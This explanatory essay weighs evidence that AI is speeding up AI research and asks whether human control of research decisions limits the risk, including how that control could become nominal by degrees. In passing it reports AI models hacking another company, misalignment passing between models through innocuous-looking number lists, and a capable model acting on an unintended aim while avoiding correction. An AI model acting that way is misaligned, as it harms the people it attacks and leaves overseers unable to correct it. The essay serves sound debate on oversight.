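Anthropic's example of a doubled pace is an 81-fold gain in one year. Compute still contributes its usual factor of 3, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27 instead of their usual 3. That equals three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share are uncertain.

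Researchers also need compute for experiments, so faster labour alone won't produce discoveries at the same rate. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two inputs matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't change, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who make discoveries faster also use up the easy ones sooner, so the help they get from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

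| What has to speed up | Main assumption | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | METR's estimate is about right | About 2 times |
| Compute multipliers | Training compute grows at its old rate | 2 to 3 times |
| Research labour at the start | Labour and experiment compute matter equally | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour now | Months of faster progress have used up easy ideas | About 10 times |

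A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days for every day that passed outside, with thinking, reading and conversation all ten times faster, which is different from having a team of ten. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes the agreement, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

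The estimate depends heavily on experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's similar model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, tripling the rate of progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If compute grows in proportion to labour, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

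This argument rests on incentives, not on records of how Anthropic used its machines. METR's confidence about training compute may not count against it, because a company can use more compute for experiments without changing how fast its main training runs grow. The tenfold figure will remain a plausible calculation rather than a measurement until someone publishes how much compute goes into experiments.

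Thomas Kwa (2026), also at METR, derives a lower minimum from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. He argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, a small example of people relying on AI to judge how much AI helps them.

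### How much faster people could go while still in charge

Amdahl's law applies to setting directions just as it does to reviewing code. Suppose that setting directions takes 5% of the work on a project, in line with the "single-digit percentage" in Anthropic's scenario, and that AI makes the other 95% instant. The project then speeds up by

1 / 0.05 = 20 times

and can't go any faster. Twenty weeks of work now take one week, which people spend entirely on deciding what to do. If the other 95% becomes ten times faster instead of instant, the speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 6.9.

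Research could go 20 times faster while people still set every direction and took as long over each decision as they do now. A large increase in speed therefore doesn't prove that people have given up control, which partly supports the argument that human control limits the risk.

But once everything else is instant, the only way to speed up further is to spend less time deciding. Halving that time raises the limit on the speedup from 20 to 40. A company that wanted to go faster would therefore be under pressure to shorten the step that keeps people in charge. Its researchers would also lose the weeks between decisions, when they now read, talk to colleagues and sometimes change their minds.

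The same law applies to Cotra's figure. If AI made researchers ten times faster at the same work, at most a tenth of their old job could still take as long as it used to. But AI also changes the work. A researcher who can test ten ideas overnight doesn't have to choose the best one beforehand, so quick experiments can replace some human judgement, though not the judgement about what counts as a good result.

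### Losing control by degrees

The main reason not to be reassured by human control is that it can become nominal without anyone crossing a clear line. A company might let its agents decide when to restart crashed training runs. If that works well, it might let them choose training settings, and then pick which small designs to test at a larger scale. Each step is reasonable because the agents did well at the last one. If people hand over 5% of their remaining decisions every month, they still make 54% of the original decisions after a year and 29% after two years.

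*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. They generally expected AI agents to turn gradually from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in companies. The interviewees were split on whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency.

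People who think human control limits the risk can reply that gradual change gives people many chances to notice a problem and take decisions back. Some decisions also can't be handed over gradually. Starting a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is a single event, and a company can require a named person to approve it no matter how much else it automates.

Human control limits the risk as long as somebody can still take the decisions back from the agents. An engineer who has directed agents for two years may still know how training code works, but a new employee may never have written any. Meanwhile, the codebase will have grown, mostly through changes that no person has read closely. The company could still cancel a run, but it might have trouble continuing the research without the agents. In practice, its staff would then be choosing between following the agents' plan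 and stopping the research.

A company can guard against this by deciding early which decisions people will keep making, before the agents become better at making them. Any such list would be somewhat arbitrary, but like a legal driving age, it can work if people can tell whether it is being followed. The company could then plant flawed proposals, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, to test whether the people making these decisions still catch mistakes.

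### Whether a company would refuse

Even people with time and good information may not want to stop development. Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. It argued that one company halting alone would change little except who was in the lead.

That may be true of any one company, but all of them can reason this way. If three leading companies each wait for the other two to stop, none will, even though each chief executive has full authority to stop. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, so the problem isn't simply that executives fail to see the danger.

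Acceleration also puts a company that pauses further behind competitors that continue. A four-week pause meant giving up about 1.2 points on AECI at the earlier rate, compared with about 2.2 at the present rate. Executives may therefore find it hardest to stop when their models are improving fastest.

On the other hand, OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals. The pause was short and came soon after OpenAI's models had hacked another company, so it is a good sign for how companies might respond to obvious trouble. It would be harder to stop over a vague suspicion about a model that is doing excellent work, and no public case shows a company doing so for long.

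Rules that bind all developers would make it easier for any one of them to refuse. Tadepalli favours regulations that restrict compute for research, because such compute may account for much of the acceleration. Inspectors could in principle check compliance without reading any patches or judging whether an engineer's approval was effective. A limit on compute would slow research directed by people as much as research directed by agents, so it would give people more time but would not show who was in charge.

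### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

Sceptics argue that AI research depends on more than writing code quickly. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Newer models have appeared since, so these results are better evidence that judgement lags behind coding than of how large the gap is now.

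Experiments are another limit. AI can write the code for one in an afternoon, but the experiment may still have to wait for chips and then run for days. If experiments take up half of a project's time, making everything else instant only doubles its speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

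Self-reports are weak evidence too, and an emoji vote for "12 times faster" is even less reliable than a survey. METR (2026) recounted in a February progress report that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced developers down, while newer tools appeared to speed them up. The developers in the earlier trial had thought AI was making them faster. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's staff survey in May, it also cited its previous research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

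Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* frames the question more strictly, as whether Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no help from AI but did four hours of work in every hour. In April, its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely. He had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Their surprise makes it less likely that METR's finding simply reflects what its team expected.

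AI capabilities can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while even if people invent it without AI's help.

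AI companies benefit when investors believe that their models can build better models. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public. These are good reasons to discount a dramatic claim, but they don't explain why Anthropic's public statement in August made the acceleration sound smaller than its private report did. Companies have an interest in seeming advanced to investors and safe to regulators, so their statements could overstate or understate their progress.

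These doubts weaken the forecasts more than they weaken METR's finding that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require each gain to keep producing further gains, which a shortage of compute or judgement could prevent. But none of these bottlenecks ensures that humans keep authority over the research, because a company slowed by a lack of chips could still let its agents decide how to use the few it had.

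### Safe decisions and unsafe models

Another weakness of the reassuring argument is that people can control how a model is made without controlling what it does. They could set every goal, study every change and authorise every run, and still produce a model that pursues something they didn't intend. Nobody can determine everything a model has learned by inspecting its weights. The experiments in which owl preferences and misalignment passed from one model to another through lists of numbers show how people could approve harmless-looking data and get an unexpected result.

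The risks of a self-directing system can arise before AI takes over its own development. A single model that people built by ordinary methods can pose them if it is capable enough to act on an unintended aim and avoid correction. AI-assisted engineering can also help people build such a model sooner.

An AI model can pose large risks even if it is called a tool. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, and this ability would be just as dangerous if a criminal used it, whether a person or an agent had designed the model's training. "Human control" in this setting also means control by a few people at a few companies, and a leader who used such a model to gain power over others would still be in full control of it.

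### What depends on who decides

The speed of progress affects everyone in much the same way whoever directs it. If models become able to attack computer networks in one year instead of two, their defenders have one year less to prepare, even if a human researcher chose every experiment. The case for better security, independent testing, limits on dangerous uses and telling outsiders sooner when development speeds up therefore doesn't depend on whether AI is modifying itself.

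Who makes these decisions matters much more for whether mistakes persist. Suppose a model tends to pass a fault on to its successor, and effective review gives people an independent 50% chance of catching it in each generation. The fault then has about a 3% chance of surviving five generations. If approval is a formality with only a 5% chance of catching it each time, the fault has about a 77% chance of surviving. These numbers are invented, and some faults would escape even a very good reviewer, but five careful reviews can remove most of the risk from a fault that people can recognise.

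Who directs the development of a model also affects what a government or a company should do when something goes wrong. If a research director ordered the harmful work, others can question that person, change the incentives or appoint someone else. If agents chose the work and nobody reviewed it, replacing the director won't help much. The company would have to restrict what the agents can change, find out why they chose that work, and check the successors they have already helped to train.

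The reassuring argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that effective human control makes people more likely to notice a bad direction and correct it before it carries over into the next model. Such control doesn't make a capable model harmless, and it won't slow development unless the people in charge choose to slow it. At a company where people sign off on changes they don't understand, even the benefit of catching mistakes early is mostly lost.
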